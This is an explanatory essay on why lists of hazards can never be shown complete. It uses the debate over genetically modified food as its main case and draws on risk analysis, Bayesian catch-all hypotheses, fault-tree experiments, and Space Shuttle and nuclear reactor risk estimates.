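# Unknown hazards and the limits of risk lists, with the safety of genetically modified food as the case

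## What is the argument from harms that nobody has listed?

People who oppose a new technology often argue that, whatever tests a product has passed, it may still do harm of a kind that no tester thought to look for. This argument from unlisted harms is common in the dispute over genetically modified (GM) food, which comes from crops with DNA changed by genetic engineering. Farmers have grown such crops on a large scale since 1996, and regulators in many countries have approved them for eating. Opponents reply that an approval covers only the harms on the regulator's list, while supporters argue that every food people have ever eaten could also cause harms that nobody has listed.

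In September 2014, commenters on an online forum for people interested in reasoning went through the whole argument in a handful of comments. One side argued that most things are bad to eat, so anyone offering a new food owes the public some evidence that it is safe. Someone objected that nearly all crops have been genetically changed by older methods. Another commenter replied that every new crop, GM or not, then needs a track record roughly in proportion to how far it departs from existing crops. They also disagreed over the phrase "no reason to think" that GM food does harm, which can mean that people looked and found nothing, or that nobody looked. A participant on the other side said that the complaint tends to shift from "we have not looked" to "we have not looked enough" once researchers look, and then, when they look harder, to "we can never look enough", because something may always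 have slipped past. The participant granted that the last two complaints can both be true.

They are three different claims, though, and they need different answers.

"We have not looked" is a claim about the research record. A reader commenting in the Stanford Social Innovation Review made it, arguing that nobody can say GM products are safe without long-term epidemiological studies, which track disease across whole populations, and that such studies are impossible unless the products are labeled. This claim is specific enough to check, and the way to answer it is to produce an existing study or do a new one. If something prevents the study, as the missing labels do here, people can argue about removing that obstacle.

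Someone who says "we have not looked enough" accepts that studies exist but questions how much they could have found. A three-month feeding trial gives little information about a disease that takes ten years to appear. To answer this objection, one has to name a harm, specify its size, and work out whether the existing tests would probably have caught it. The forum participant suggested roughly the same approach, which was to ask whether anyone can think of something concrete that could go wrong, look into it, and then estimate the expected utility of growing the crop (the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability). More searching always costs money, so at some point it stops being worthwhile, though reasonable people will disagree about where that point is.

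"We can never look enough" is true of GM maize, ordinary maize and water. No experiment can count for or against it, because no list of hazards can be proved complete. A useful reply has to address how much a harm that nobody can name should count in a decision against benefits that people can name. The forum participant thought that letting such harms override everything else would also have stopped antibiotics and the internet, but that claim needs a supporting argument.

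Someone can hold any one of these views without the others, but disputes run into trouble when people switch between them. A critic who asks for a missing study, gets it, and then says "we can never look enough" has changed the question. A defender also changes the question by answering a request for a particular missing study with the remark that nobody can prove anything safe.

### Hazard, risk and two kinds of ignorance

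A hazard is something that can cause harm, whether or not anyone has thought of it. If a protein in a new soybean triggers allergies, it is a hazard as soon as the plant exists. Risk also depends on how likely and how severe the harm is, so the same protein poses a much larger risk in a staple food than in a plant that nobody eats.

A known unknown is a question we know we cannot yet answer, such as whether a particular protein will cause allergic reactions in people who eat it every day. An unknown unknown is a hazard that nobody has thought of. All examples of unknown unknowns are historical, because naming a current one would turn it into a known unknown.

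Economists had drawn a related line much earlier. The American economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), wanted to explain why businesses make profits at all, when competition ought to push prices down to costs. Part of the answer was that some hazards cost a business no more than any other expense. A champagne maker loses bottles that burst, but a nearly constant proportion of them burst, so the maker adds the loss to the price. Nobody can say whether a particular building will burn, but an insurer who covers thousands of buildings can turn fire into a regular charge. Knight kept the word "risk" for measurable cases like these and used "uncertainty" for the ones that nobody can measure, typically because the situation is so unusual that there is no group of similar cases to count. (This is narrower than the usual sense of "risk" in safety work, where the likelihood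 may be no better than an informed guess.)

Knight remarked in passing that a business could plan without foreseeing particular events as long as it knew all the possible outcomes and the probability of each. If it knows the outcomes but not their probabilities, it faces a known unknown. If it has missed a possible outcome, it faces an unknown unknown, and the probabilities it gave the other outcomes may also be wrong, because they add up to 100% without the missing one. Knight was mostly thinking of missing probabilities. Economists still disagree about exactly what he meant by uncertainty, and on one reading he had in mind the cases in which insurance markets would collapse.

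Knight's point about counting similar cases also applies to food. People who treat a GM soybean as one more new crop variety have a long record to count from, while those who treat it as the first of its kind have almost none. Much of the dispute is about which grouping is right.

The phrase "unknown unknowns" became famous after Donald Rumsfeld, then the US defence secretary, used it at a press briefing on 12 February 2002. According to CNN's transcript, *Pentagon Briefing* (2002), a reporter asked whether there was any evidence that Iraq had tried, or was willing, to supply terrorists with weapons of mass destruction, given reports that no evidence showed a direct link. Rumsfeld answered that there are known knowns, known unknowns and unknown unknowns, "the ones we don't know we don't know", which tend to be the difficult ones. When a reporter asked whether Iraq was an unknown unknown,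 he would not say. Another protested that the question was about whether Rumsfeld knew of any evidence, not about anything unknowable. He replied that he could have said that the absence of evidence is not evidence of absence.

The protest seems fair, and people make the same complaint about the GM argument. The reporter asked a definite question and got an answer about the limits of all knowledge. Whether the slogan holds depends on the search. Finding nothing means very little if nobody looked, but it is fairly strong evidence of absence if people searched in a way that would probably have found the thing.

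Rumsfeld wrote in his memoir, *Known and Unknown*, that he heard a version of the remark from William Graham, a former head of NASA, when they sat on a commission on ballistic missile threats in the late 1990s. The commission's members worried that some intelligence briefers, when they had no information about a possible activity, inferred that it was not happening. This mistake led to misjudgements of other countries' missiles. Critics of GM food suspect regulators of making a similar mistake.

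Engineers had been using the idea for decades by then, mostly when discussing costs. The Pentagon's OSD Historical Office describes a 1968 study for the Aerospace Industries Association in which Hudson Drake, of the aircraft maker North American Rockwell, distinguished two kinds of technical problem. Contractors could estimate fairly precisely the cost of problems they knew about and believed they could solve, but not the cost of "unanticipated unknowns". On the C-5A transport plane, for instance, standard steel brakes proved inadequate and the makers had to develop new ones from beryllium. Every project in the study had needed substantial technical revision during development. Jonathan Lighter (2011), in *unknown unknowns*, a posting to the American Dialect Society's mailing list, found the modern phrase in US Senate hearings on the defence budget in 1969, when people in the trade were already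 shortening it to "unk-unk".

In the same email thread, David Barnhart added the qualification that what is unknown to one group may be known to another. Rumsfeld's memoir gives the attacks of 11 September 2001 as an example of an unknown unknown. But according to Integration and Implementation Insights' *Looking in the right places to identify "unknown unknowns" in projects*, investigations after terrorist attacks, train derailments and space shuttle disasters commonly find that somebody on the project had the key knowledge but it never reached the people in charge. Other surprises come from interactions between parts that everyone understood separately. A deliberate search for both kinds can turn some unknown unknowns into known ones, but it cannot show that none are left.

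### Four ways to change a crop

Every method of improving a crop changes its DNA, the molecule that carries a plant's inherited instructions. A gene is a stretch of DNA, and most familiar genes contain the instructions for making a protein. The methods differ in how much DNA they change and how much of that change the breeder chooses.

In conventional breeding, the breeder crosses two plants, and each offspring gets its own mixture of the parents' tens of thousands of genes. The breeder keeps the plants with the wanted trait and repeats the process, often for many generations, without choosing the individual DNA differences. A cross with a wild relative can bring in long stretches of unfamiliar DNA along with the one gene the breeder wanted.

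In mutation breeding, breeders create new variation by exposing seeds or plant tissue to radiation or DNA-damaging chemicals. The cells repair the damage imperfectly, which leaves changes scattered more or less at random through the plant's DNA. Breeders then grow large numbers of plants and look for a useful one. They have released more than 3,000 varieties this way, including Rio Red grapefruit and the brewing barley Golden Promise, and most countries require no special safety review of them.

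Genetic engineering starts from a known DNA sequence. The engineer takes a gene, often from another species, attaches the control sequences it needs to work in a plant, and gets it into plant cells. To do this, the engineer can use *Agrobacterium*, a soil bacterium that naturally transfers DNA into plants, or shoot in tiny metal particles coated with DNA. With these methods, the engineer knows what goes in but does not control where in the genome it lands, and the insertion can disturb the DNA around it. Developers therefore make many altered plants and keep the few that grow well and carry a clean insertion.

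Gene editing lets the engineer choose where in the genome to make a change. In CRISPR, the best-known method, a short guide molecule leads an enzyme to a matching site, where the enzyme cuts the DNA. When the cell repairs the cut, it often drops or adds a few DNA letters, which is enough to switch a gene off. The engineer can also supply a template for a specific change or a whole new gene. The enzyme sometimes cuts similar sites elsewhere. The finished plant need not contain any DNA from another species, and governments disagree about whether to regulate such plants as GM crops.

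Soybean, maize, cotton and canola (a type of oilseed rape) cover nearly all the land under GM crops. Most of these plants tolerate a weedkiller, make an insect-killing protein from the bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (hence "Bt" crops), or do both. People mostly eat GM crops as ingredients: soybean, canola and cottonseed oil, maize starch and syrup, and, in North America, beet sugar. They also eat meat, eggs and milk from animals raised on GM feed. Refined oil and sugar contain hardly any protein or DNA from the plant. But South Africans eat GM white maize as a staple, Bangladeshis eat Bt aubergine, and Americans eat GM papaya and a little GM squash, potato and apple. Because GM foods differ this much, a harm that would matter in maize porridge eaten daily might be irrelevant in refined oil.

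### What the two sides hold

Critics hold that harms nobody has tested for are a reason to withhold approval. They argue that people eat staple foods every day for life, so even a small or slow harm could affect many people. People have crossed and selected plants for thousands of years but have moved single genes between species for only a few decades. The developer also profits from the new crop and controls much of the information about it, while consumers often have no label and no way to avoid it. They conclude that the developer should carry the burden of proof and that ignorance about a product's effects should count against it.

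Defenders hold that nobody has ever proved any food safe in the sense that critics demand. Layla Katiraee (2015), in *Why no one will ever "prove that GMOs are safe"*, uses water as an example. "Water is safe" is too broad to test, so a researcher has to narrow it, perhaps to whether people who have lived in the San Francisco Bay Area for 10 to 20 years and drink two to four cups of tap water a day get breast cancer more often than the national average. If they do not, the researcher has failed to reject the null hypothesis, the starting assumption that there is no difference. That adds one piece of evidence but leaves other doses, other places and every other disease untested. Katiraee concludes that safety can only be relative, so the question is whether a GM crop carries more risk than its conventional counterpart. She argues that anyone who thinks it does should name a harm and show evidence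 for it, because "we just don't know enough" is not a testable hypothesis.

Neither camp is uniform. Knight Science Journalism's *Some GMO advocates say Bill Nye isn't the science guy* (2014) relays the journalist Keith Kloor's account of how a 2005 television episode by the science presenter Bill Nye divided supporters of GM crops. Some thought Nye had misrepresented the science, while others thought he was right to address people's fears.

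The best objections to Katiraee came from a reader who commented on the post. The reader wrote that water is a poor comparison because every GM crop is different, and that "GMOs do not cause harm" is a sentence like "cars do not cause harm". Most people, the reader added, already know that food carries risks and want to hear who is managing them and how. The reader's example was Cry9C, the insecticidal protein in StarLink maize, which US regulators had approved only for animal feed because they could not rule out allergies. It turned up in taco shells in 2000. StarLink shows that a protein not approved for human food can get into the food supply, but it is a weaker example of an unlisted harm because regulators had already listed allergy as a risk and restricted the maize for that reason.

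In reply, Katiraee conceded that both "GMOs are safe" and "GMOs cause harm" are far too broad, and that an engineered food could hurt people through real mechanisms, which is why developers test for them. The original post had already acknowledged that funding only studies with a plausible mechanism might miss harms that scientists did not yet understand, but Katiraee thought that chasing every speculation with limited money would be worse. The reader agreed that no one can prove GM food safe, and asked instead for safety questions fitted to each new crop, which would change as the engineering became more complex.

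## Why can a list of hazards not be shown complete?

The complaint that "we can never look enough" rests on a point of logic that applies to any list of hazards, whether for maize or nuclear reactors. Calling such a list complete means claiming that no hazard exists outside it. This is a universal negative, a claim that there are no cases of a certain kind. Some universal negatives are easy to prove. We can show that there is no elephant in a room by looking, because the room is a limited space and everyone can recognise an elephant.

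Nobody has defined the full set of hazards a food could have. To check a list, a regulator would need a second list that contained every hazard, but anyone who had that second list would use it instead. In practice, the regulator asks other experts, reads accident reports and adds any new hazards it finds. Each addition proves that the earlier list was incomplete, and the longer list may be incomplete too. A search that finds nothing more can at most make that less likely, and only if the searchers would have recognised a hazard they had no description of.

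A list-maker can leave out fewer hazards by using broader entries. "Allergy to the new protein" omits allergies to the plant's other proteins, "allergy" omits poisoning, and "illness" omits very little. But a tester can get some idea of which experiment to run from "allergy to the new protein" and not from "illness". Most attempts to make hazard lists complete involve this trade-off.

### Risk as a list of scenarios

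Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, gave risk analysts a widely used definition that has the list built into it. They start from three questions about a course of action: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Each answer is a triplet (s, p, x), made up of a scenario, its probability and the damage it would do. Kaplan (1997), in *The Words of Risk Analysis*, gives the example of a fire or explosion with a likelihood of 0.01% that would cause $100,000 of damage and two injuries. The risk of the action is the whole set of triplets:

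R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, for i = 1, 2, …, N

Kaplan and Garrick objected to the common formula "risk is probability times consequence" because multiplying the two can make a rare disaster look the same as a frequent mishap.

Under their 1981 wording, analysts list all the scenarios they can think of. In the later paper, Kaplan added a small "c" to the formula, for "complete", and explained that analysts want all the possible scenarios, "or at least all the important ones". Analysts can know that they listed everything they thought of, but not that they listed everything important, because nobody can judge an unlisted scenario unimportant without knowing what it is.

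Critics of the Reactor Safety Study, a 1975 US government analysis of nuclear accidents, had already made this complaint. As Kaplan and Garrick paraphrase them, any analysis can cover only a finite number of the infinitely many possible scenarios. However careful the analysts are, the critics will therefore worry about scenarios they did not think of and never be satisfied. Opponents of GM food make almost the same argument.

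Kaplan and Garrick accepted the point about risk analysis but rejected the conclusion that nobody should build reactors. Whatever a country does instead also has risks, and an analysis of those will be incomplete for the same reason, so incompleteness by itself is not a reason to prefer one option over another. This seems right, and it also applies to food, since people who avoid GM maize eat something else. But it does not follow that the unlisted risks are equally large. They could differ between a plant that people have eaten for centuries and one that left the laboratory last year, and we need evidence about the plants to know whether they do.

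Kaplan and Garrick also proposed repairing the list by adding one more category, s with the number N + 1, for "other". By definition it contains every scenario that the analysts left out, so the set is now logically complete. They admitted that this looks like a trick but thought it was a little more than that, because it turns an emotional question about the things nobody has thought of into the question of what probability to give "other". No scenario in the category has happened yet, since the analysts would otherwise have listed it by name, and each year of operation without such a surprise is some evidence that the probability is low.

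That argument assumes that people notice a new kind of accident when it happens, as they usually do with reactors. But a food could slightly raise the rate of a common disease for years before anyone connected the two, and until then analysts would keep recording no events in the "other" category.

Wortman and Kee (2022), in *Uncertainty Quantification in Reactor Safety*, reject the idea of putting a number on undiscovered failures. Their example is a shutdown at the South Texas Project nuclear plant on 18 December 1995. An electrical fault tripped the reactor at full power, and 3 of its 57 control rods, which should drop fully into the core, stopped slightly short of the bottom. The rods had passed their drop test after the last refuelling, but the test timed only the fall from release until the rods began to brake, and these rods got stuck after that. Investigators found that fuel assemblies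 already used in the reactor were becoming prone to buckling, which nobody had known to be a problem in reactors of that type. The reactor still stayed shut down because the design had a large enough safety margin.

Wortman and Kee argue that engineers can calculate probabilities only from the information they have, which does not include failures that nobody has discovered. Engineers therefore cannot calculate the total chance of failure, because they cannot be sure that nothing relevant remains to be discovered.

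Part of this disagreement is about the meaning of "probability". Kaplan and Garrick use it for a degree of confidence, which people can always state. Wortman and Kee want it to be a number that the available information determines. On either view, writing "other" at the bottom of the table does not identify any new hazards, and it would not have led anyone at South Texas to time the last few inches of the fall.

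### What does "something else" predict?

Philosophers of science have the same problem with theories, and they call the entry for "none of the above" the catch-all. *The Appraisal of Theories* (Salmon, 1990) credits the name to a 1970 essay by the philosopher Abner Shimony. The statistician Leonard Savage had already mentioned a catch-all "something else" in a discussion published in 1962, and *G.A. Barnard* (Mayo, 2014) reprints part of that discussion.

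The catch-all matters because of Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) / P(E)

P(H) is the probability of a hypothesis H before the evidence E comes in, and P(H | E) is its probability afterwards. P(E | H), the likelihood, is how probable the evidence would be if H were true. P(E), the overall probability of the evidence, is the difficult term, because it is the sum of prior probability times likelihood over every possible hypothesis. If the named hypotheses do not cover every possibility, the sum must also include a term for the catch-all.

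In the 1962 discussion, the statistician George Barnard asked how anyone could work that term out. The hypothesis that a penny is fair predicts heads half the time, but what is the probability of heads given "something else"? Savage granted that this probability would be vague, but thought that "something else" was usually very improbable. When Dennis Lindley, another statistician, called the probability of "something else" ε, the usual symbol for a tiny quantity, Barnard answered that ε might be anything up to 1 and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance". Salmon considered the likelihood on the catch-all utterly intractable. The catch-all contains every hypothesis that nobody has thought of yet, so working out what it predicts would mean forecasting how science will develop.

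An example in *New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) shows how much can depend on the missing term. A food inspector wants to know whether a restaurant takes the required precautions against food poisoning. If it does, each dish has a 1% chance of carrying a harmful strain of *Salmonella*, and if it does not, the chance is 20%. She orders five dishes, and her test strips come out positive for all five. If she thought the two possibilities equally likely beforehand, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is careless. Then she realizes that the strips may be contaminated, which would make them test positive whatever the food was like. Suppose that, if she had thought of this earlier, she would have given it a probability of only 1% and split the rest evenly between the other two possibilities.

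| Hypothesis | Chance of five positives | Probability afterwards, without the strips hypothesis | Probability afterwards, with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen takes precautions | 0.00000001% | 0.00003% | practically 0% |
| Kitchen does not | 0.032% | 99.99997% | 1.6% |
| Strips are contaminated | 100% | not considered | 98.4% |

An explanation she would have thought unlikely becomes by far the most likely one. She could have put "something else" on her list from the start, but she could not have said how strongly five positives supported it.

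The ratio between the two original hypotheses stays the same, however, so a careless kitchen is still more than three million times as probable as a careful one. Salmon's way round the catch-all uses this fact. When someone compares two named theories, P(E) appears in both calculations and cancels out, so the catch-all is no longer needed. This is enough to choose the better of two theories, but it does not help much with safety, because someone who worries about unlisted harms is asking about the catch-all itself. *Bayesians sometimes cannot ignore even very implausible theories* (Fitelson and Thomason, 2008) argues more generally that Bayesians cannot always leave out theories they find very implausible, or ones that nobody has thought of yet, and the inspector's first conclusion shows why.

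According to Wenmackers and Romeijn, Shimony advised including the catch-all but giving it no number. They follow this advice by treating its probability as an unknown between 0 and 1 throughout the calculation, and they take each new hypothesis out of the catch-all when somebody proposes one. But Shimony did not think that an open mind required general suspicion. In *Vindication*, a reply to a critic, he discusses investigators who have looked for bias in a sample and are satisfied that there is none. Some bias may remain, but he argues that scepticism would block all inquiry if a possible bias that nobody can specify were enough to discredit every check.

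### Theories that nobody had thought of

So far, it is only logically possible that the catch-all contains anything. The philosopher Kyle Stanford has argued from the history of science that scientific theories usually do have alternatives that nobody has thought of yet.

Scientists often argue by elimination. They rule out all but one of the explanations they have considered and accept the one that remains, which is safe only if the true explanation was among them. Stanford argues in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006) that scientists have repeatedly failed to meet this condition. In virtually every field, they could think of only one or a few theories that fitted the evidence well, and later work produced radically different theories that the same evidence supported just as well. The evidence people had when they accepted Aristotle's mechanics, for example, equally supported the later theories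 of Descartes and Newton, which nobody had yet imagined. Stanford calls this the problem of unconceived alternatives. Virmajoki, who quotes the book at length in *Limits of conceivability in the study of the future* (2022), stresses that the problem differs from the old sceptical point that there might always be another theory, because the historical record gives a reason to believe that there is one.

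The main objection is that science has changed. Peter Godfrey-Smith and Patrick Forber have argued that even if today's scientists are individually no more imaginative than Newton, their communities may be better at covering the alternatives. Godfrey-Smith points to their size and to how well information flows between them. Stanford (2015), in *Unconceived alternatives and conservatism in science*, replies that the most important changes made science worse at covering alternatives. Until the middle of the nineteenth century, most scientists were amateurs with private money or patrons, and they could pursue almost any idea they liked. Professionals need their colleagues' approval to get jobs and grants, and colleagues tend to favour what they already believe. Stanford cites an experiment in which reviewers rated made-up studies supporting conventional treatments higher than studies with equally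 strong evidence supporting unorthodox ones.

This shows that reviewers are conservative, but it does not measure how many theories anyone has missed. A much larger number of scientists could still produce more alternatives in total, even if each has less freedom. Stanford's stronger point is that an improvement, however large, would not show that scientists now cover all the possibilities.

It is less clear how far the argument applies to hazards. Stanford's examples are fundamental theories, while many hazards can be explained without a new theory. Engineers had long known that reactor parts change in service, but at South Texas they had overlooked one particular effect of those changes. A systematic search seems more likely to find such an oversight than a new fundamental theory, although there are also many more oversights to find. An unexpected effect of a food may also be harmful, harmless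 or even beneficial. The historical pattern is a reason to expect surprises from a new food, but it is very little help in predicting how dangerous they will be.

### Lists that people can prove complete

Three light switches, each either on or off, have exactly eight settings, and anyone can list them all. The list is provably complete because whoever described the switches also defined their possible states. Real switches can also jam halfway or catch fire, so a list that covers every state in the description may still leave out some that occur in practice.

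Another way to get a complete list is to pair an event with its negation. For example, when the operator presses the button, the pump either starts or does not start. Even someone who knows nothing about pumps can see that this list is complete, because it names no causes. "Does not start" covers a burnt-out motor, a power cut and a fault that no engineer has ever seen.

The entry that completes a list has to be a real negation of the others. The French physicist Pierre Duhem, whom Wenmackers and Romeijn quote, observed that if two theorems in geometry contradict each other and one is false, the other must be true. Two competing hypotheses in physics can both be false, since light, for example, might be neither particles nor waves. In the exchange that Mayo reprinted, Savage gave a subtler example, the question "What is the melting point of californium?" The question seems to cover every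 possibility because any temperature can be the answer, but californium, a radioactive metal, might turn straight into gas or behave like glass, and then it would have no melting point. The statement "Californium melts below 900 degrees or it does not" covers those cases too.

Safety engineers rely on such divisions in two kinds of diagram, which Kaplan describes as trees growing out of an event or into one. An event tree starts from something going wrong, such as a power cut, and branches on questions about what happens next, like whether the backup generator starts or whether the cooling pump runs. Two yes-or-no questions give up to four branches and ten give up to 1,024, and the probabilities of all the branches add up to 100%. A fault tree starts from an outcome, such as "the pump does not start", and works back to its possible causes.

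In *A Bayesian Solution to Incompleteness in Probabilistic Risk Assessment*, a 2018 presentation with a co-author from NASA, Everett and Dezfuli note that engineers hold the two diagrams to different standards. They doubt that anyone would accept an event tree whose probabilities added up to less than 100%, yet risk models typically include only the known causes of an accident. The probability of failure calculated from such a model therefore covers only the causes that somebody thought to include. Everett and Dezfuli would add a branch for unknown causes wherever a model breaks an event down into causes. Even then, an event tree is complete only from its starting event onwards, and engineers cannot use its yes-or-no questions to find out which starting events to consider.

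Dividing by negation is useful if someone can observe which side occurs. If a pump fails to start in 3 of 1,000 trials, that count includes failures whatever their cause, whereas adding up the probabilities of the known causes may give a lower figure. For food, the matching division is whether or not people who eat the new maize fall ill more often than they would on the conventional variety. This covers every harm that shows up as extra illness, including kinds that nobody has listed. But to find out which is true, researchers have to follow enough people or animals for long enough, and if they find extra illness, they still have to work out why.

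### More combinations than anyone can test

Even a complete list would not make complete testing possible. Suppose that a food contains 1,000 substances, that chemists have identified all of them, and that the only remaining worry is that some three of them are harmful together. The number of ways to choose three substances from 1,000 is

1,000 × 999 × 998 / 6 = 166,167,000

The division by six corrects for the six orders in which the same three substances can be picked. A laboratory that tested 1,000 mixtures a day would need about 455 years to test them all. Testing each substance at a low, a medium and a high dose multiplies the number of tests by 27, to about 4.5 billion. Testing short and long exposure in infants, older children, adults and the elderly multiplies it by another eight, to almost 36 billion. These totals do not include mixtures of four substances.

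Nobody tests food this way. Toxicologists can set aside many combinations based on what they know about how the substances act in the body, and they can feed animals the whole food, which exposes them to the actual mixture. Both shortcuts rely on assumptions about which differences matter, so they could miss an interaction if those assumptions are wrong. The same is true for ordinary maize. If genetic engineering added one new substance to the 1,000 and changed nothing else, it would create 499,500 new groups of three, about 0.3% as many as the conventional plant already had. Critics doubt that nothing else would change, and researchers can investigate whether it does.

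### Is anything serious missing?

Nobody knows that a list of a food's hazards is complete, and nobody could show that it is. This does not mean that something serious is missing from the list. Suppose that a regulator has listed twelve hazards of a new potato and that, by luck or skill, these are all the hazards there are. The regulator still does not know that the list is complete and could not prove it. The same is true of a list that leaves out serious hazards, so the lack of knowledge or proof does not help anyone tell whether a list is complete.

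A critic who claims that a list omits a serious hazard needs evidence about that list or others like it. For example, analysts may have missed serious hazards when they drew up earlier lists in the same way, or test animals may have fallen ill in a way that nothing on the list explains. A flaw in how analysts built the list is weaker evidence, but they can try to fix it. Tosoni, Salo and Zio (2017) report that the Finnish nuclear regulator raised such a concern about a proposed nuclear waste repository at Olkiluoto, remarking that the scenario methods might be partly lacking in "comprehensiveness". Analysts can respond by covering more of the ways in which conditions at the repository might develop, though they can never show that they have covered them all.

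## How much do hazard lists miss, and can the missing part be estimated?

A critic who suspects that a hazard list omits something serious can point to the record of earlier lists. Most of the evidence comes from engineering, where people usually notice failures. It suggests that risk analyses often miss a good deal and that their readers underestimate how much.

### The car that would not start

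In *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein describe an experiment they first published in 1978 on whether people notice gaps in a fault tree. They gave college students a chart of the reasons a car might fail to start. The full version had six branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh entry for all other problems. The students estimated how many of every 100 failures each entry caused. The 93 students who saw the full version attributed an average of 7.8 to other problems.

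Two more groups saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Their instructions warned that the listed categories were probably incomplete, and that the tree had an "other" entry for this reason. The first pruned tree lacked the starting, ignition and mischief branches. Students with the full tree had attributed 39 failures in 100 to those three, so "other" should have risen from 7.8 to 46.8, but it rose only to 14. The students gave most of the missing share to the branches they could still see. The battery's share, for example, rose from 26 failures in 100 to 43.

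| Who saw a pruned tree | Number of people | "Other" on the full tree | What "other" should have been | What they gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first pruned tree | 29 | 7.8 | 46.8 | 14.0 |
| Students, second pruned tree | 26 | 7.8 | 61.1 | 22.7 |
| Mechanics, first pruned tree | 16 | 6.0 | 44.1 | 21.5 |

The mechanics averaged about 15 years of experience, but Slovic and colleagues concluded that they were almost as insensitive to the gaps as the students. That seems slightly harsh, since the mechanics moved about 41% of the share that should have gone to "other", compared with 16% for students with the same tree. However, only 29 mechanics took part, including those who saw the full tree, so the difference may be due to chance.

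The experiment measures consistency rather than accuracy, because the figures for what "other" should have been come from other people's guesses, not repair records. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations for why people got it wrong, which they called availability, ambiguity and credibility. Roughly, people may fail to think of the missing causes, be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or trust whoever drew the chart to have included the main ones. That trust would be fairly reasonable for a student, but less so for a regulator reading a developer's own list of hazards.

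In a second experiment, people who saw a pruned tree also gave lower estimates of how often cars fail to start for any reason. These results are a problem for Kaplan and Garrick's plan to give the catch-all a probability, because people tend to choose a number for "other" that is far too low.

### The Space Shuttle

An official risk estimate can be far from what engineers later believe, as it was for the Space Shuttle. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett collected analysts' estimates, made over 28 years, of the chance of losing the crew on a Shuttle flight. Most came from probabilistic risk assessment, in which analysts build event trees and fault trees and add up the probabilities of the accidents in them.

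| When | How analysts made the estimate | Chance of losing the crew, per flight |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | Engineering judgement | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| 1983 | More use of failure data | About 1 in 35 |
| 1995 | NASA's first in-house risk assessment, limited in scope | 1 in 131 |
| 1998 | A similar, unpublished analysis | 1 in 234 |
| 2003–2010 | Full assessments after the *Columbia* accident | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

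Hamlin (2011), in *Shuttle Risk Progression*, used the programme's latest risk model, which drew on 30 years of flights and both fatal accidents, to work out how dangerous the earlier flights had been. For the first flight, in 1981, the answer was about 1 in 12. The 1982 estimate was therefore too low by a factor of somewhere between 80 and 800. (The estimates from the 1990s are for a safer vehicle, because the redesign after the *Challenger* accident cut the risk by about 40%.)

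The figure of 1 in 12 also comes from a model, but we can check it against the flight record. *Challenger* broke up on the 25th flight. If each of the 24 earlier flights had a 1 in 12 chance of disaster, the chance that all of them would avoid it was (11/12)²⁴, or about 12%. With the 1983 estimate of 1 in 35, it would have been about 50%. If the hindsight figure is right, NASA was rather lucky, but a 12% chance is not low enough to make the figure hard to believe.

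Benjamin and colleagues then estimated the risk that a detailed assessment would have found just before the *Challenger* launch, without the knowledge from the two accidents. The actual risk was about five times that estimate. Before the 87th flight, in 1997, the ratio was still about three.

However, Benjamin and colleagues classify both accidents as underappreciated risks, so these factors do not measure the size of the unknown unknowns. Engineers knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets could fail in the cold and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, but they gave both too low a probability, largely because earlier flights had gone well. A listed hazard with a negligible probability gets about as much attention as one missing from the list.

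Hamlin found that the risk fell in steps. It hardly improved over the first 25 flights, and it fell substantially only after the accidents had shown engineers what the main dangers were. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, to comply with a government directive, more debris hit the orbiter and the total risk rose by about 80%. Even a complete list of hazards would have needed revising after this change.

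### Other rockets, and reactors

Other new rockets had early surprises too. Benjamin and colleagues studied 19 families of launch vehicle from 1957 to 1999. About 28% of the early launches failed, compared with 7% of all launches. For the American Atlas, which was developed from scratch, the early risk from all causes was about three times the risk from known causes. For the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were built under extreme time pressure, it was about ten times. The two risks were almost the same for the Delta. It was developed from the Thor, which had failed in five of its first ten launches, so engineers had already found and fixed most of the unexpected problems. These ratios are rough because most of the early rockets had no risk assessments, and Benjamin and colleagues had to infer the known risk from later failure rates.

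The comparison gives some support to the forum commenter who wanted the track record required of a new crop to be proportional to how much it differs from existing crops. The Delta needed less of a record of its own because the Thor's record could also be used as evidence for it.

For nuclear power, Benjamin and colleagues revisit the Reactor Safety Study, which critics had faulted for leaving out scenarios that nobody had thought of. The Study estimated the chance of a core melt at 1 in 20,000 per year of reactor operation. By the end of 2012, commercial reactors worldwide had run for 15,080 reactor-years and had three such accidents, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima, a rate of about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year. Only Fukushima arose from a known kind of risk. At Three Mile Island, the control room lacked the instruments operators needed to work out what was wrong, and the Study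 had not allowed for this. At Chernobyl, the operators made errors of a kind that analyses did not cover at the time.

Three accidents allow only a rough estimate of the rate. If the Study's figure had been right for every reactor in the world, the probability of three or more core melts in that time would have been about 4%, so bad luck is an unlikely but possible explanation. The Study was also about American reactors, and two of the accidents happened elsewhere. Still, its critics were right that it left out important causes.

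Benjamin and colleagues conclude that, for complex systems with little operating experience, unknown and underappreciated risks together are typically about four times as large as the known ones. This estimate comes mostly from spacecraft, which work close to their physical limits and whose failures are usually observed, so there is no good reason to apply it to food. But it does seem that food analysts who count only the known causes will also tend to underestimate the total risk, and by more when what they are analysing is less familiar.

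### Comparing analyses with one another

People who cannot wait for accidents to reveal missing hazards can compare one analysis with another. They need some outside standard because an analysis can pass every check on its own contents and still leave hazards out. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), for example, a hazard-analysis tool built on a language model analysed itself and listed 15 hazards. Each hazard was linked to at least one of 156 unsafe actions, and each unsafe action had a safety rule. But the tool's procedure guaranteed most of those links, and checking them would not have revealed a hazard missing from the list.

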